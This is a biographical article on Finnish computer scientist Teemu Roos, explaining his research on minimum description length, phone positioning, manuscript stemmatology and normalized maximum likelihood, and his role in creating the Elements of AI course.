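# Teemu Roos: from information-theoretic machine learning to AI literacy

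## Education and doctoral research in Helsinki, to 2007

Teemu Roos is a Finnish computer scientist who works on machine learning and information theory. He has been a full professor at the University of Helsinki since January 2020. Outside the field, people mostly know him as the lead instructor of Elements of AI, a free online course. He earned his degrees in Helsinki, the last a doctorate in 2007 on methods for drawing conclusions from data.

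### Learning, codes and description length

In machine learning, a computer finds patterns in data and uses them to make predictions, instead of following hand-written rules. Suppose a mail program has seen 200 messages containing the word "lottery", and the recipients marked 190 of them as junk. The program can then estimate that the next such message has about a 95 percent chance of being junk. But some patterns in past data are accidental, and a program that is flexible enough will always find a few of them, a problem researchers call overfitting.

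Code length is the number of bits needed to write data down. An outcome of probability p ideally takes log2(1/p) bits, so more likely outcomes get shorter codes. If a weather station reports sun half of the time, cloud a quarter of the time, and rain and snow an eighth of the time each, it can send these four reports as 0, 10, 110 and 111. These codes average 1.75 bits per report, against 2 bits if all four had the same length. With better predictions of the weather, the station could compress the reports further.

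Jorma Rissanen, a Finnish information theorist, turned this link into the minimum description length (MDL) principle for choosing between models. It prefers the model that gives the shortest total description, counting the bits needed to describe the model and those needed to describe the data with its help. If 100 coin tosses give 80 heads, a fair-coin model needs 100 bits. A model with an 80 percent chance of heads needs about 72 bits for the tosses and about 7 more to state the number of heads, 79 in all, so MDL prefers the biased coin. With 53 heads, a biased model saves only a quarter of a bit on the tosses but still needs the extra 7, so MDL prefers the fair coin. The principle guards against overfitting because an extra parameter must save more bits in describing the data than it takes to state.

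### From billing software to research

Roos finished school in Janakkala, in southern Finland, in 1994 and then studied computer science, with minors in mathematics and philosophy. He expected to become a programmer, but in an interview with Kimberly Nevala for the podcast *Pondering AI*, he says a part-time developer job changed his mind. He was working on a billing system for a large telecom operator, the specifications left nothing to invent, and the routine became "pretty damn dull". His courses on artificial intelligence and machine learning interested him more, so he kept studying. His CV lists one job of this kind, at the IT company Tieto from June 1997 to May 1999, which overlapped with work as a teaching and research assistant at the university.

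In 1999 he joined CoSCo (Complex Systems Computation), a Helsinki research group that Petri Myllymäki had co-founded. It specialised in Bayesian and information-theoretic modelling and did much applied work with companies. He also spent three months that year at Telecom Italia's research laboratory in Turin. He wrote his master's thesis, *A Statistical Modeling Approach to Location Estimation* (May 2001), under his earlier surname, Tonteri. Myllymäki and Henry Tirri, a professor of computer science, supervised it.

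Its introduction briefly discusses the possible abuse of location data. Tonteri writes that nobody seems to expect scientists and engineers to worry about such things, and he quotes J. Robert Oppenheimer's remark about going ahead with whatever is "technically sweet" and arguing about it later. He then notes that regulators are dealing with the problem and returns to the subject of radio waves. Two decades later, he told Nevala that he had taken courses in moral philosophy as a student but could not really connect them with computing at the time.

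Roos began doctoral study in September 2001, in the same group and with the same two supervisors, although Tirri left for Nokia's research centre during that time. Roos also made two visits to CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science in Amsterdam, where the MDL theorist Peter Grünwald worked. Roos dates the first visit to 2003 on his home page, but his CV lists it as five months in 2002. The year is much more likely 2002 than 2003, because the CV also lists a Dutch travel scholarship for August to December 2002, which matches the length of the visit. The second visit, in 2005, lasted two months.

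Grünwald and Rissanen both became Roos's co-authors. In the preface to his doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Information-Theoretic Methods for Data Analysis* (2007), Roos singles them out among the people who shaped his work and calls their guidance "irreplaceable".

### The thesis

Roos defended the thesis on 9 June 2007. His opponent, the outside expert who questions the candidate in public, was Alon Orlitsky of the University of California, San Diego. The thesis collects six papers under three headings: statistical learning theory, in which researchers look for guarantees that hold whatever process generated the data; the Bayesian approach, in which probabilities are degrees of belief, updated as data arrive; and MDL. The MDL papers deal with tracing the copying history of old manuscripts and removing noise from signals.

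Roos acknowledges that the thesis is a loose collection, in which only one of the six papers cites another. He presents this as an advantage, on the grounds that someone with several tools need not treat every problem as a nail. Probability and its "cousin", the code length, connect the work, and code length appears even in the part on learning theory. One bound he reviews there limits how far a prediction rule's true error rate can exceed its error rate on the training data, by a margin that grows with the rule's code length. With 1,000 training examples and 95 percent confidence, the margin is 7 percentage points for a rule that takes 10 bits to write down and 19 for a rule that takes 100. Simpler rules therefore have better guarantees, for much the same reason that MDL favours them.

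In the thesis, Roos claims the main contributions to the paper on positioning and the three papers in the MDL part. For the paper on unseen cases, he credits Grünwald with some of the main results, including one of the two theorems. For the paper on Bayesian classifiers, he credits Hannes Wettig, a fellow CoSCo researcher, with most of the experiments, and Wettig and Grünwald with some of the other main contributions.

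### Locating a phone from its signals

The oldest of the six papers, *A Statistical Modeling Approach to Location Estimation* (2002), grew out of the master's thesis. Around 2001, an ordinary mobile phone could measure the strength of signals from nearby transmitters, but little else that helped to locate it. The standard method, cell-ID, reported the position of the transmitter in use, normally the strongest. Geometric methods converted measurements into distances or angles and looked for the point where they met, which works badly when noisy measurements contradict each other. Roos, Myllymäki and Tirri instead modelled how strong each signal should be at each place, allowing for noise so that any combination of readings was possible, even if unlikely. They then looked for the place that made the actual readings most probable.

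The model is a linear regression, that is, a weighted sum fitted to data:

mean received power = transmitted power + b0 + b1·ln(d) + b2·φ·ln(d)

Power is in decibels, d is the distance to the transmitter, and φ is the angle in degrees between the direction the antenna points and the direction of the phone. Individual readings scatter around the mean in a bell curve of width σ. With the paper's simulation values (b1 = −10, b2 = −0.04), doubling the distance lowers the mean power by about 7 decibels in front of the antenna and about 12 behind it.

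If the phone recorded every signal, ordinary least squares would give the weights in one step. But a GSM phone reported only the six to eight strongest channels. About the rest one knows only that they were no stronger than the weakest channel on the list. Throwing these cases away biases the model: where a transmitter is usually faint, the phone records it only on the occasions when it happens to be strong, so the model comes to expect too much power there. Roos and colleagues dealt with this by means of the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, a general method for fitting models to incomplete data:

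1. Fit the regression to the recorded readings alone, as a rough start.
2. For each unrecorded signal, work out the value that the current model expects, given that the signal lies below the known limit. Work out the expected squared error as well.
3. Refit the weights with the expected values in the gaps, and compute σ from the expected squared errors. (Treating the filled-in values as real measurements would make the data look less noisy than they are.)
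4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The fit to the actual observations never gets worse from one round to the next, so the procedure moves towards a maximum, though possibly only a local one. In a test with 40,320 artificial readings, seven eighths of them unrecorded in this sense, it converged after 573 rounds. It estimated b1 at −9.73 and b2 at −0.0398, close to the true values of −10 and −0.04.

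To locate a phone, the method computes the probability of the phone's readings for each small square of a map, say 50 metres by 50, and reports either the best square or the average position weighted by probability. Here too, missing signals are informative, because a phone that does not detect a transmitter is probably not next to it. In a simulated network of 64 transmitters, the average error was 279 metres, against 1,092 metres for cell-ID.

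That comparison favors the method because the simulated readings came from the same model that the method assumes. The simulation therefore could not show whether real radio waves fit that model. Roos and colleagues report similar or slightly better accuracy from a field trial with two industrial partners, but they were not free to publish the details.

The evidence from indoor Wi-Fi is better. In *A Probabilistic Approach to WLAN User Location Estimation*, Roos, Myllymäki and colleagues (2002) used no physical model of how the signal travels. They recorded signal strengths at 155 known points in an office of 16 by 40 metres, and their program learned the distribution of readings at each one. At 120 separate test points, with 20 readings at each, the best version was off by 1.56 metres on average. The much simpler nearest-neighbour method, which picks the stored point with the most similar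 readings, was off by 1.67 metres, so the probabilistic method improved accuracy only slightly when the user stood still. It helped more with a single reading, as for someone on the move, when the best probabilistic version was off by 2.57 metres and nearest neighbour by 3.71.

Two of the five authors, Pauli Misikangas and Juha Sievänen, worked at Ekahau, a Helsinki company that developed positioning systems for wireless networks. The university group and the company had already presented the approach together at a workshop in September 2001 (slides by Misikangas, Sievänen and colleagues, 2001). Roos is also an inventor on a location-estimation patent by Myllymaki, Tirri and colleagues, and his home page refers visitors who want "working products" to Ekahau. His CV lists no post at the company.

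### Errors on cases never seen before

A standard measure of how well a program has learned is its error rate on new cases drawn from the same source as the training data. Some of these may be exact repeats of training cases, which a program can get right by memory alone. The off-training-set error is a stricter measure that counts only cases that did not occur in training.

The stricter measure matters because of David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorems. They show, roughly, that every learning algorithm's off-training-set error on yes-or-no questions is exactly one half when averaged evenly over all possible ways of labelling the cases, which is no better than guessing. Wolpert concluded that, without prior assumptions, performance on the training data is "meaningless" as a guide to unseen cases, and that the usual tools of learning theory are "ill-suited" to studying them.

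In *Generalization to Unseen Cases*, Roos, Grünwald and colleagues accept the theorems but reject both conclusions. They start by observing that the standard error and the off-training-set error can differ by no more than the probability that a new case repeats a training case. Suppose that probability is 10 percent and the standard error is 5 percent. At worst, all the errors fall among the 90 percent of cases that are unseen, which makes the off-training-set error 5/90, or about 5.6 percent.

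That probability is unknown, but the training data can be used to bound it, by the reasoning behind the birthday paradox. One of the paper's data sets holds 569 breast-cancer records with no duplicates. If the 569 most common kinds of record made up more than about 10.6 percent of all cases, around 60 of the records in the sample would be of those kinds. The chance that 60 draws from 569 equally likely kinds all differ is only about 4 percent, and it is even lower if some kinds are likelier than others. The absence of duplicates therefore implies, with 95 percent confidence, that the common kinds make up less than about 10.6 percent of cases. The training set contains at most 569 kinds, so the chance that a new case repeats one of them is also below that figure.

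This limit on the gap holds simultaneously for all prediction rules and for any source of data, so adding it to an ordinary bound on standard error gives a bound on error for unseen cases. For example, a rule fixed in advance might err on 10 percent of the 4,177 records in another of the paper's data sets, which also has no duplicates. A textbook bound would put the rule's standard error below 11.9 percent. Adding the new bound's 3.8 points puts its error on unseen cases below 15.7 percent, with at least 90 percent confidence in the two bounds together.

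This is compatible with the theorems, which average over all possible worlds. In most of those worlds the labels are effectively random, so a simple rule fixed in advance would almost never fit a large training set well. The bound applies within each world separately, so if such a rule does fit well, that is evidence about the world one is in. The theorems still hold in that the bound can't guarantee that any rule will fit, or rank learning algorithms before the data arrive.

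The result also depends on duplicates being rare. Roos and colleagues computed the bound for 17 public data sets, and for 11 of them it was below 0.17. For a different breast-cancer set, with 236 repeats among 699 records, it was 1.0, which is uninformative. Continuous measurements do repeat in practice because people round them, although some learning theorists had argued that the distinction doesn't matter because such measurements never repeat exactly. Roos, Grünwald and colleagues (2005) also presented the work in Brussels that October at the Belgian-Dutch conference on artificial intelligence, and Roos's CV lists a best-paper award from that meeting.

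### When two kinds of classifier coincide

The remaining result connects Bayesian networks and logistic regression, two methods that had developed separately. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others, together with a table of probabilities for each variable. It can be used as a classifier by computing the probability of one variable, such as whether a patient has flu, from the others. Logistic regression, an older statistical method, adds up a weight for each observed feature and converts the total into a probability.

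A small example shows why they might be the same. Suppose half of the patients have flu, fever occurs in 80 percent of flu patients and 20 percent of the others, and cough occurs in 60 and 30 percent. In the simplest network, called naive Bayes, fever multiplies the odds of flu by 4 and cough multiplies them by 2, so the odds for a patient with both are 8 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, ln 4 + ln 2 = ln 8, which is a logistic regression with weights 1.39 and 0.69.

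The same trick turns every such network classifier into a logistic regression. The reverse does not always work, because regression weights can take any value while the probabilities in a table must add up to one. Roos, Wettig and colleagues (2005), in *On Discriminative Bayesian Network Classifiers and Logistic Regression*, found a condition under which it does. The condition applies to a modified diagram that keeps only the variables that bear directly on the prediction and connects all the variables that point to the predicted one. The two models can express exactly the same predictions if, in this diagram, any two variables with arrows to the same third variable also have an arrow between them. Naive Bayes meets this condition, as do some richer networks in common use. Wettig, Grünwald and colleagues had published an earlier version in *When Discriminative Learning of Bayesian Network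 Parameters Is Easy* (2003).

The quick way to fit a network is to count frequencies, which makes it describe all the variables well. If the only aim is to predict flu, it can be better to tune the probabilities for that prediction alone, but no formula does this, and a program that searches step by step may get stuck on a minor peak. Logistic regression has no minor peaks, so where the two models coincide, a simple uphill search will find the best fit. Roos and colleagues also showed that the condition matters by constructing data that produce several separate peaks for a three-variable network that violates it.

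In their experiments on 18 public data sets, tuned naive Bayes predicted probabilities better than ordinary naive Bayes on 11 sets. Its accuracy was higher on only 5 sets, equal on 2 and lower on 11. The losses in accuracy were mostly small, while the gains could be large. On a set of tic-tac-toe positions, accuracy rose from 70 to 98 percent. Ordinary naive Bayes compared best on small data sets, where the tuned version tended to overfit. When Roos defended his thesis, it was still not known whether the condition on the diagram was necessary or merely sufficient.

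## Research posts and work on data compression, 2007 to 2016

Roos stayed in Helsinki after his doctorate. According to his *CV*, he was a postdoctoral researcher and university lecturer at the computer science department and the National Library of Finland from September 2007 to April 2011. According to his home page, he also had a three-year postdoctoral post from August 2008 at the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology (HIIT), a joint research unit of the University of Helsinki and Aalto University. The CV does not list this post separately. He became a senior researcher at HIIT in May 2011 and a tenure-track assistant professor at the University of Helsinki in April 2013.

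In March 2011 the university's chancellor also made him a docent, a Finnish academic title for experienced researchers. His test lecture was on "Cauliflower complexity" (Kurtén, 2011, *Teemu Roos appointed Docent*). "Complexity" here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A Romanesco cauliflower is simple by this measure because its intricate shape repeats one pattern at many scales.

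He spent four months at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2008. From February to April 2010 he visited the MIT group of Tommi Jaakkola, who had reviewed his thesis manuscript, and from January to April 2012 he was a visiting fellow at the University of Cambridge. He made shorter visits to the Finnish Institute in Rome in 2013 and to universities in California in 2015. In 2009 he received the Cor Baayen award of ERCIM, a European research consortium for informatics and mathematics. Two grants that began the same year supported his work on old manuscripts. The university gave 120,000 euros, and the Finnish Cultural Foundation gave 200,000 for workshops that he ran with Petri Myllymäki and the historian Tuomas Heikkilä.

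### Family trees of manuscripts

Before printing, scribes copied texts by hand, including the errors of earlier scribes. In stemmatology, scholars use these shared errors to work out which manuscript came from which, and usually draw the result as a family tree called a stemma. With dates and a map added, a stemma can show historians how a text spread.

Roos, Heikkilä and Myllymäki (2006) treated reconstructing a text's copying history as a minimum description length (MDL) problem in *A Compression-Based Method for Stemmatic Analysis*. Given a tree of the copies, one can write out a single copy in full and describe each of the others by its differences from its presumed source. Placing similar copies next to each other leaves fewer differences to describe, so the best tree is the one with the shortest total description.

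Roos and colleagues measured how much information a copy added to its source using gzip, an ordinary compression program that replaces repeated passages with short references to their earlier occurrences. They compressed the source and the copy together and subtracted the compressed size of the source alone. Gzip needs a few extra bytes even for an identical copy, so the tree with the lowest total sometimes showed a long passage disappearing for several generations before a scribe reinvented it word for word. They therefore counted an identical copy as adding zero bytes. They also ignored differences between "&" and "et" and between "v" and "u", which reflect a scribe's habits more than his source.

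Many copies have disappeared. The method puts the surviving texts at the tips of the tree and lost copies at the branching points, and it has to fill in what the lost copies contained. It cuts the texts into matching segments of 10 to 20 words and assumes that each lost copy had, in each segment, a version that survives somewhere. With 50 lost copies and five versions of a segment there are still about 10^35 combinations. Dynamic programming, a technique that solves a large problem by building up from small ones, makes this manageable. For a lost copy i with two branches a and b below it, the program computes

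cost_i(j) = min_k [C(x_k | x_j) + cost_a(k)] + min_l [C(x_l | x_j) + cost_b(l)]

where C(x_k | x_j) is the gzip cost of turning version j of the segment into version k. The result is the lowest cost of everything below i if i contained version j. A surviving text costs nothing for the version it has and infinity for any other. The program works from the tips to the top, adds the cost of writing out the top version, picks the cheapest, and traces the choices back down. In the example this takes about 2,500 comparisons per segment.

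That calculation scores one tree, but 52 texts allow about 10^78 trees, so Roos and colleagues searched them by simulated annealing. The program starts with an arbitrary tree and makes small random changes, such as swapping two branches. It keeps every change that lowers the score and, to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre tree, some that raise it. It accepts these with probability exp(−increase/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls slowly to zero. A change that adds 10 bytes has a 37 percent chance of acceptance at T = 10 and less than 1 percent at T = 2.

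In his thesis, Roos illustrates the method with five texts of four words each, cut into single words. The first reads "sanctus henricus ex Anglia" ("saint Henry from England"). The other four begin with "beatus". Two of these spell the names "henricus" and "Anglia", and the other two spell them "Henricus" and "anglia". Within each pair, one text has "ex" and the other has "in".

Writing out the first text takes 27 bytes. In the best tree, a change from "sanctus" to "beatus" (5 bytes) separates this text from the rest. Changes from "henricus" to "Henricus" and from "Anglia" to "anglia" (3 bytes each) separate the two texts with the new spellings from the others. The change from "ex" to "in" (3 bytes) happens twice, once in each pair. The total is 27 + 5 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 44 bytes. A tree that placed the two "in" texts together would need that change only once, but it would need both capitalization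 changes twice, for a total of 47 bytes.

The main experiment used all 52 known medieval versions of the Latin Legend of St Henry, a bishop who, by tradition, was murdered in Finland in the 1150s. The versions run from 23 to 942 words and differ in nearly a thousand places. Roos and colleagues produced the first computer-generated family tree of the legend, using runs of up to 2.5 million steps. The tree put many manuscripts next to ones that scholars already believed were related to them, and suggested some groups that nobody had noticed. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since the true tree is unknown and the earlier results it was compared with came from Heikkilä's own study of the legend.

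The method has built-in limits. The total compressed size is practically the same whichever text one starts from, so the tree has no root and does not show which version is oldest. A tree also cannot represent a text that a scribe copied from two sources, a practice common enough that the field has a word for it, contamination. The first problem Roos and colleagues listed was that gzip does not model how scribes make mistakes.

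### Tests with known answers

Testing the accuracy of such methods requires texts whose true history is known. Roos, Heikkilä and Myllymäki organised a public challenge using such texts in 2006 and 2007 (University of Helsinki challenge website). For the main data set, they and 17 volunteers copied an old Finnish poem about Bishop Henry's death with pencil and paper (University of Helsinki data description). Contestants received 37 of the 67 copies, some with large parts removed. The challenge had three other data sets (University of Helsinki list of challenge data). Two were also copied by hand, one from an English translation of the German poem *Parzival* and the other from a French translation of a Swedish essay by Stig Dagerman. The third was the real Legend of St Henry, which could not be scored because its true tree is unknown.

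The score takes three texts at a time and checks whether the first is closer to the second or to the third, counting links in the tree. It is the percentage of cases in which the estimated tree agrees with the true one. Guessing gives about 50. The University of Helsinki results page includes these scores:

| Method | Finnish poem | *Parzival* | Dagerman essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roos, Heikkilä and Myllymäki | 76.0 | 79.9 | 76.9 |
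| Maximum parsimony | 74.4 | 77.8 | 74.5 |
| Neighbour joining | 64.4 | 81.5 | 76.2 |
| CompLearn | 52.7 | 81.5 | 70.6 |
| ParsimonySplits | 56.8 | 83.7 | 71.6 |

The organisers ran their own method for comparison only. It came first of ten on two of the three texts and fifth on *Parzival*. It most resembles maximum parsimony, a method from evolutionary biology that looks for the tree with the fewest changes, and scored about two points higher each time. Most of its accuracy therefore probably comes from the idea the two methods share, with compression adding a little. Parsimony programs are also faster, according to the online lexicon of stemmatology at the University of Helsinki.

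CompLearn's poor score on the Finnish poem was puzzling because the program also uses compression and had done very well on the family trees of biological species. In *Some Observations on the Applicability of Normalized Compression Distance to Stemmatology*, Merivuori and Roos traced part of the problem to missing text. CompLearn measures the distance between two texts by dividing what one adds to the other by the size of the larger. Suppose two copies of a 1,000-character text are perfect except that both lack the same 200 characters and each lacks a different 100 more. The distance between the copies is then roughly 100/700, or 0.14, while the distance from each to the complete text is 300/1,000, or 0.30. Damaged manuscripts therefore cluster together whether or not they are related. When Merivuori and Roos filled each gap with words drawn at random from the same place in the other texts,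 the score rose from 53 to 61 percent, still well below 76 percent.

Even at 76 percent, many relationships in the tree are wrong, and a historian working with real manuscripts can't tell which. Roos took up this problem in a later talk, "The Computer Says 'Maybe'", at a workshop in the University of Bergen's *studia stemmatologica* programme. He warned that scholars may end up trusting such a program blindly, with no realistic idea of how uncertain its output is.

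### A code for the worst case

Gzip is a general-purpose tool. For a statistical model, MDL theorists have a code with a stronger justification, normalized maximum likelihood (NML). It keeps the worst-case regret as small as possible, where regret means the extra bits a code uses beyond those needed by the member of the model that fits the data best in hindsight. For data x and a model with adjustable parameters θ,

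NML(x) = m(x) / C, with m(x) = max_θ p(x; θ) and C = the sum of m(x) over all possible data sets.

If a coin of unknown bias lands heads twice, the best-fitting coin is one that always lands heads, which gives the result probability 1. Two tails likewise get probability 1 from a coin that always lands tails. For one head and one tail, in either order, the best fit is a fair coin, which gives probability 1/4. The four values 1, 1, 1/4 and 1/4 add up to 2.5, so they must be divided by 2.5 to serve as probabilities, which gives 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Encoding two heads then takes log2(1/0.4), or about 1.32 bits, compared with 0 using the best-fitting coin. Encoding a head followed by a tail takes about 3.32 bits, compared with 2 using the fair coin. The regret, which is the number of extra bits, is log2 2.5, or about 1.32, for every sequence.

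No other code has a lower worst-case regret. Probabilities must add up to one, so a code that gives some sequence more probability than NML does must give another one less, and its regret on that other sequence is above 1.32 bits. NML's regret also grows slowly with the amount of data. For 100 tosses, C is about 13.2, so the regret is about 3.7 bits, whereas stating the number of heads separately takes nearly 7.

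The sum is difficult to compute because it has a term for every possible sequence, and 100 tosses have 2^100 sequences. For coins, grouping the sequences by the number of heads leaves only 101 terms, but most models have no such shortcut. Practical compression raises a further problem, because a compressor usually encodes one symbol at a time and needs the probability of each symbol given the ones before it. Computing the probability of just the first toss directly from the definition requires a sum over 2^99 possible continuations.

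Barron, Roos and Watanabe (2014), in *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation*, avoided this for some models by proving that NML can be written exactly as a weighted sum of a limited number of the model's own distributions. For two tosses, three coins are enough: one that always lands heads with weight 0.3, one that always lands tails with weight 0.3, and a fair one with weight 0.4. This mixture gives two heads a probability of 0.3 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.4, the same as NML. The probability that the first toss is heads is 0.3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5, so after one head the chance of another is 0.4/0.5, or 80 percent. The calculation doesn't require a list of continuations, and for 100 tosses the sum has 101 terms at every step.

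The formula looks like a Bayesian one, with weights in place of prior degrees of belief in each coin, except that these weights can be negative. Barron and colleagues give a model with three possible outcomes and three distributions: (1/2, 1/2, 0), (0, 1/2, 1/2) and (2/7, 3/7, 2/7). The highest probability of each outcome is 1/2, so NML gives each outcome 1/3. The only weights that achieve this are −2/3, −2/3 and 7/3. The outcome probabilities remain positive, but a degree of belief cannot be negative, so NML has no ordinary Bayesian counterpart in this model.

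The speedup from this result depends on the model. The number of terms equals the number of different values that a sufficient summary of the data can take. This is small for coin tosses, where only the number of heads matters, and can be very large for other models. The weights also depend on the choice of coins. With evenly spaced biases, negative weights appeared from 10 tosses on and became very large as the number of tosses grew. Placing more of the coins near the extremes kept the weights nearly even, except at the two ends.

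### Noise and movement

Roos had already used NML in his thesis to remove noise from signals. A wavelet transform rewrites a signal as a sum of short waves of different lengths and positions. Most natural signals need only a few large waves, while noise spreads evenly over all of them, so dropping the small ones removes much of the noise. Rissanen had proposed keeping the number of waves that gives the shortest description, but Roos and his co-authors found that this kept too many when the noise was strong. They added the bits needed to state which waves are kept, about 670 bits for 100 waves out of 4,096. They also let the typical size of the waves vary with scale and direction, and averaged over many possible selections. On a standard test signal, Rissanen's method raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 19.8 to 25.2 decibels and theirs raised it to 33.5, compared with 32.6 for the best of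 three rival methods. On a photograph, their method reached 25.7 decibels and the same rival reached 26.8. Roos notes that specialised image methods were better than any of those he compared.

He also worked on measuring information in human movement. The paper "Information capacity of full-body movements" received an honorable mention for best paper at CHI 2013, a large human-computer interaction conference in Paris. Roos invited visitors there to try a demonstration that used Kinect, a motion-sensing camera. The project also launched a web server where people could compute the information capacity of their own motion-capture recordings.

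### The 2019 review of MDL

Peter Grünwald published a long book on MDL in 2007. In *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, Grünwald and Roos (2019) review what had happened since. They acknowledge that MDL had not come into very wide use, because it required knowledge of both statistics and information theory, and because many of its methods were either slow to compute or depended on somewhat arbitrary restrictions.

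They answer the first objection by explaining MDL without codes. In the coin example, NML gives the first head a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.8. If the penalty for each prediction is log2(1/p), the two penalties are 1 and 0.32, which add up to 1.32, the code length for two heads. The penalties always add up to the code length, so the model with the shortest code is the one with the lowest total penalty for predicting each outcome from the earlier ones. Choosing that model is close to the familiar practice of testing a model on data it has not seen.

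The arbitrary restrictions come from cases where the sum C is infinite. Suppose a measurement follows a bell curve of known width and unknown centre. The best-fitting centre is always the measurement itself, so m(x) is the same for every x, and its total over the whole number line is infinite. The older remedy was to allow only centres within some range, but nothing in the problem determines where the range should end. Grünwald and Roos instead multiply p(x; θ) by a "luckiness function" v(θ) before taking the maximum, which can make the total finite without a cut-off. The function resembles a Bayesian prior, but a high value expresses the hope of good results from little data if that θ fits. One can choose it for convenience without believing that θ is likely to be true. Grünwald and Roos concede that the choice is often partly subjective.

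They describe progress on computation, citing Suzuki and Yamanishi (2018), who found explicit formulas for C in many common models, and faster methods for networks of variables. They also report that researchers had solved most of the open problems listed in the 2007 book. One newer code, the switch distribution, nearly combines the best features of AIC and BIC, two standard criteria for choosing models that statisticians had long treated as rivals.

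Grünwald and Roos, who advocate MDL, claim that these developments "mostly resolve" the practical objections. But choosing among 30 possible explanatory variables by the classical method still requires comparing about a billion subsets, unless one settles for an approximation. They also report that without modification, both MDL and Bayesian methods can perform poorly when every model under consideration is wrong, even if some of them would be useful.

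## Teaching and the making of Elements of AI, 2017 to 2020

Roos had been teaching for two decades before he led a course for the general public. He was a teaching assistant at the computer science department from 1997 to 2007. In autumn 2009 he taught a new course on his own research field, Information-Theoretic Modeling. According to his CV, the department gave him its Senior Teacher Prize in 2014, after earlier awarding him its prizes for junior and senior researchers. He became an associate professor in January 2017.

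His largest regular course was Introduction to Artificial Intelligence, which he taught every year from 2011 to 2022 to more than 200 students at a time. In the first year's slides, *Johdatus tekoälyyn* (Roos, 2011), he told students that AI researchers had mostly given up as fruitless on big questions such as "What is consciousness?" and "What happened in the Big Brother house yesterday?" Researchers instead worked on small, separate problems such as machine translation, route planning and recommendations.

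The autumn 2017 edition of the course, described in the University of Helsinki's *Introduction to AI* (2017), required good programming skills, a course in data structures and some university mathematics. Students wrote programs that planned tram journeys and played tic-tac-toe. They were warned to expect 18 hours of work a week.

### The project with Reaktor

That autumn the Finnish technology company Reaktor moved into university-owned premises at Think Corner, in the centre of Helsinki. According to the University of Helsinki, its computer scientists and Reaktor's staff then began to develop a free course on the basics of AI, without knowing whether the public would be interested. They chose to make it a massive open online course (MOOC), which anyone can join. The university and the company had never worked on a joint project before.

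According to the credits on the Elements of AI website, Ville Valtonen, then Reaktor's head of online education, created the original concept. Roos wrote the text and led the project on the university's side. Reaktor designed the appearance and user experience, and its staff helped Roos make the text accessible. Arto Hellas led the university team that built and ran the online platform. Risto Siilasmaa, the chairman of Nokia, was an adviser.

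It is unclear who approached whom. The university describes two groups that started working together, and in the podcast interview with Nevala, Roos mentions the start of the collaboration without explaining how it came about. Valtonen's credit suggests that Reaktor approached the university, but Valtonen could also have developed the concept after talks had begun. It is also unclear how Roos became the lead instructor. He was an obvious candidate, since he had taught the department's introductory AI course for six years. By early 2018 he also ran the education programme of the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), a research centre that the university had just founded with Aalto University and the research centre VTT.

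The schedule was tight. The course opened in May 2018, and Roos spent most of February and March visiting American universities, according to the travel list on his home page.

### What Roos means by AI literacy

Before choosing an audience, Roos and his partners at Reaktor interviewed many people about why AI did or did not interest them. They often met people who thought AI had nothing to do with them but cared about what happened to their data on social media or in web searches. Once these people saw the connection, they wanted to learn more. The team therefore aimed the course at "everyone who is not already interested in AI", as Roos told Nevala. He joked that the goal was to "make AI boring again". With this audience in mind, the team also chose not to start the course with robots, which would make AI seem like science fiction.

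A few months before the launch, Roos (2018) wrote an editorial, *Tekoälyn lukutaito* ("AI literacy"), for the Finnish science magazine *Tieteessä tapahtuu*. He complained that the public debate offered a choice between killer robots and wonderful applications at the push of a button. He found it strange that optimists and pessimists both talked as if AI had already caught up with people at tasks from computer vision to reading comprehension. He blamed this on a habit of discussing the consequences of AI without trying to understand the science.

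His remedy was to teach the basics of AI to people far outside the profession. He defined AI literacy as the ability to take part in public discussion of AI and to judge claims about it critically. He suggested topics such as problem solving, with sudoku as an example, and optimisation, with a public transport route planner as an example. Machine learning was perhaps the most important topic. He also wanted people to know the field's history, including the "AI winters" in which enthusiasm collapsed, so that they would be suitably sceptical of predictions.

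None of this requires programming, and Roos explicitly put understanding ahead of practical skill. He did not count building applications from ready-made tools as literacy, because someone can do that without understanding how the tools work.

The definition rests on the assumption that people who know how the methods work will judge claims about them better. That is plausible for claims about what a program can recognise in a photograph, but less obvious for claims about jobs or elections, where most of the uncertainty lies outside the program. Roos (2024) later qualified the idea in slides for a March 2024 talk, *from AI Literacy to AI Agency*, calling literacy "necessary but not sufficient" and urging educators to encourage people to act on what they know.

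### Inside the course

Elements of AI has six chapters: what AI is, problem solving, AI in the real world, machine learning, neural networks, and implications for society. Its *Course overview* lists 25 exercises. Much of the material is the same as in the campus course, but without the code. For instance, students still learn to draw tic-tac-toe as a tree of possible moves and find the best move, but by hand.

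The University of Helsinki's *Course Description* (2018), which Roos signed, sets out the rules of the course. Software checks multiple-choice and numerical answers, while other students, and sometimes instructors, review written ones. To pass, a student must complete at least 90 percent of the exercises and get at least half right. The course takes 30 to 60 hours and is worth two credits in the European system, where a full year of study is 60 credits.

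Unlike most MOOCs, Elements of AI contains no video. Heintz and Roos (2021) argue that text is easier than video for learners to skim and reread at their own pace. The designers avoided the usual pictures of brains on circuit boards, and Roos and his colleagues put jokes throughout the text.

Six of the 25 exercises are about probability. In one of them, from the section on the Bayes rule, students work out the odds of rain in Helsinki on a cloudy morning. It rains or snows on 206 days of the year and stays dry on 159, so before anyone looks out of the window the odds of rain are 206 to 159, or about 1.3 to 1. Nine out of ten rainy days start with clouds, but only one out of ten dry days does. Clouds are therefore nine times as likely on a rainy day as on a dry one, a number known as the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule then takes a single multiplication:

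posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds = 9 × 206/159 ≈ 11.7

Odds of 11.7 to 1 mean a 92 percent chance of rain, up from 56 percent before seeing the clouds. Counting days gives the same answer. About 185 rainy days and 16 dry days a year start with clouds, so it rains on 185 of those 201 days, or 92 percent.

The same rule can give a surprising answer when the event is rare. In *The Bayes rule*, students work through a cancer test example with invented numbers. Five in 100 women have breast cancer, and the test detects 80 percent of these cases but wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy women. A positive result multiplies the odds of cancer by 8, from 5:95 to 40:95, which is only about a 30 percent chance. Many people guess much higher because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

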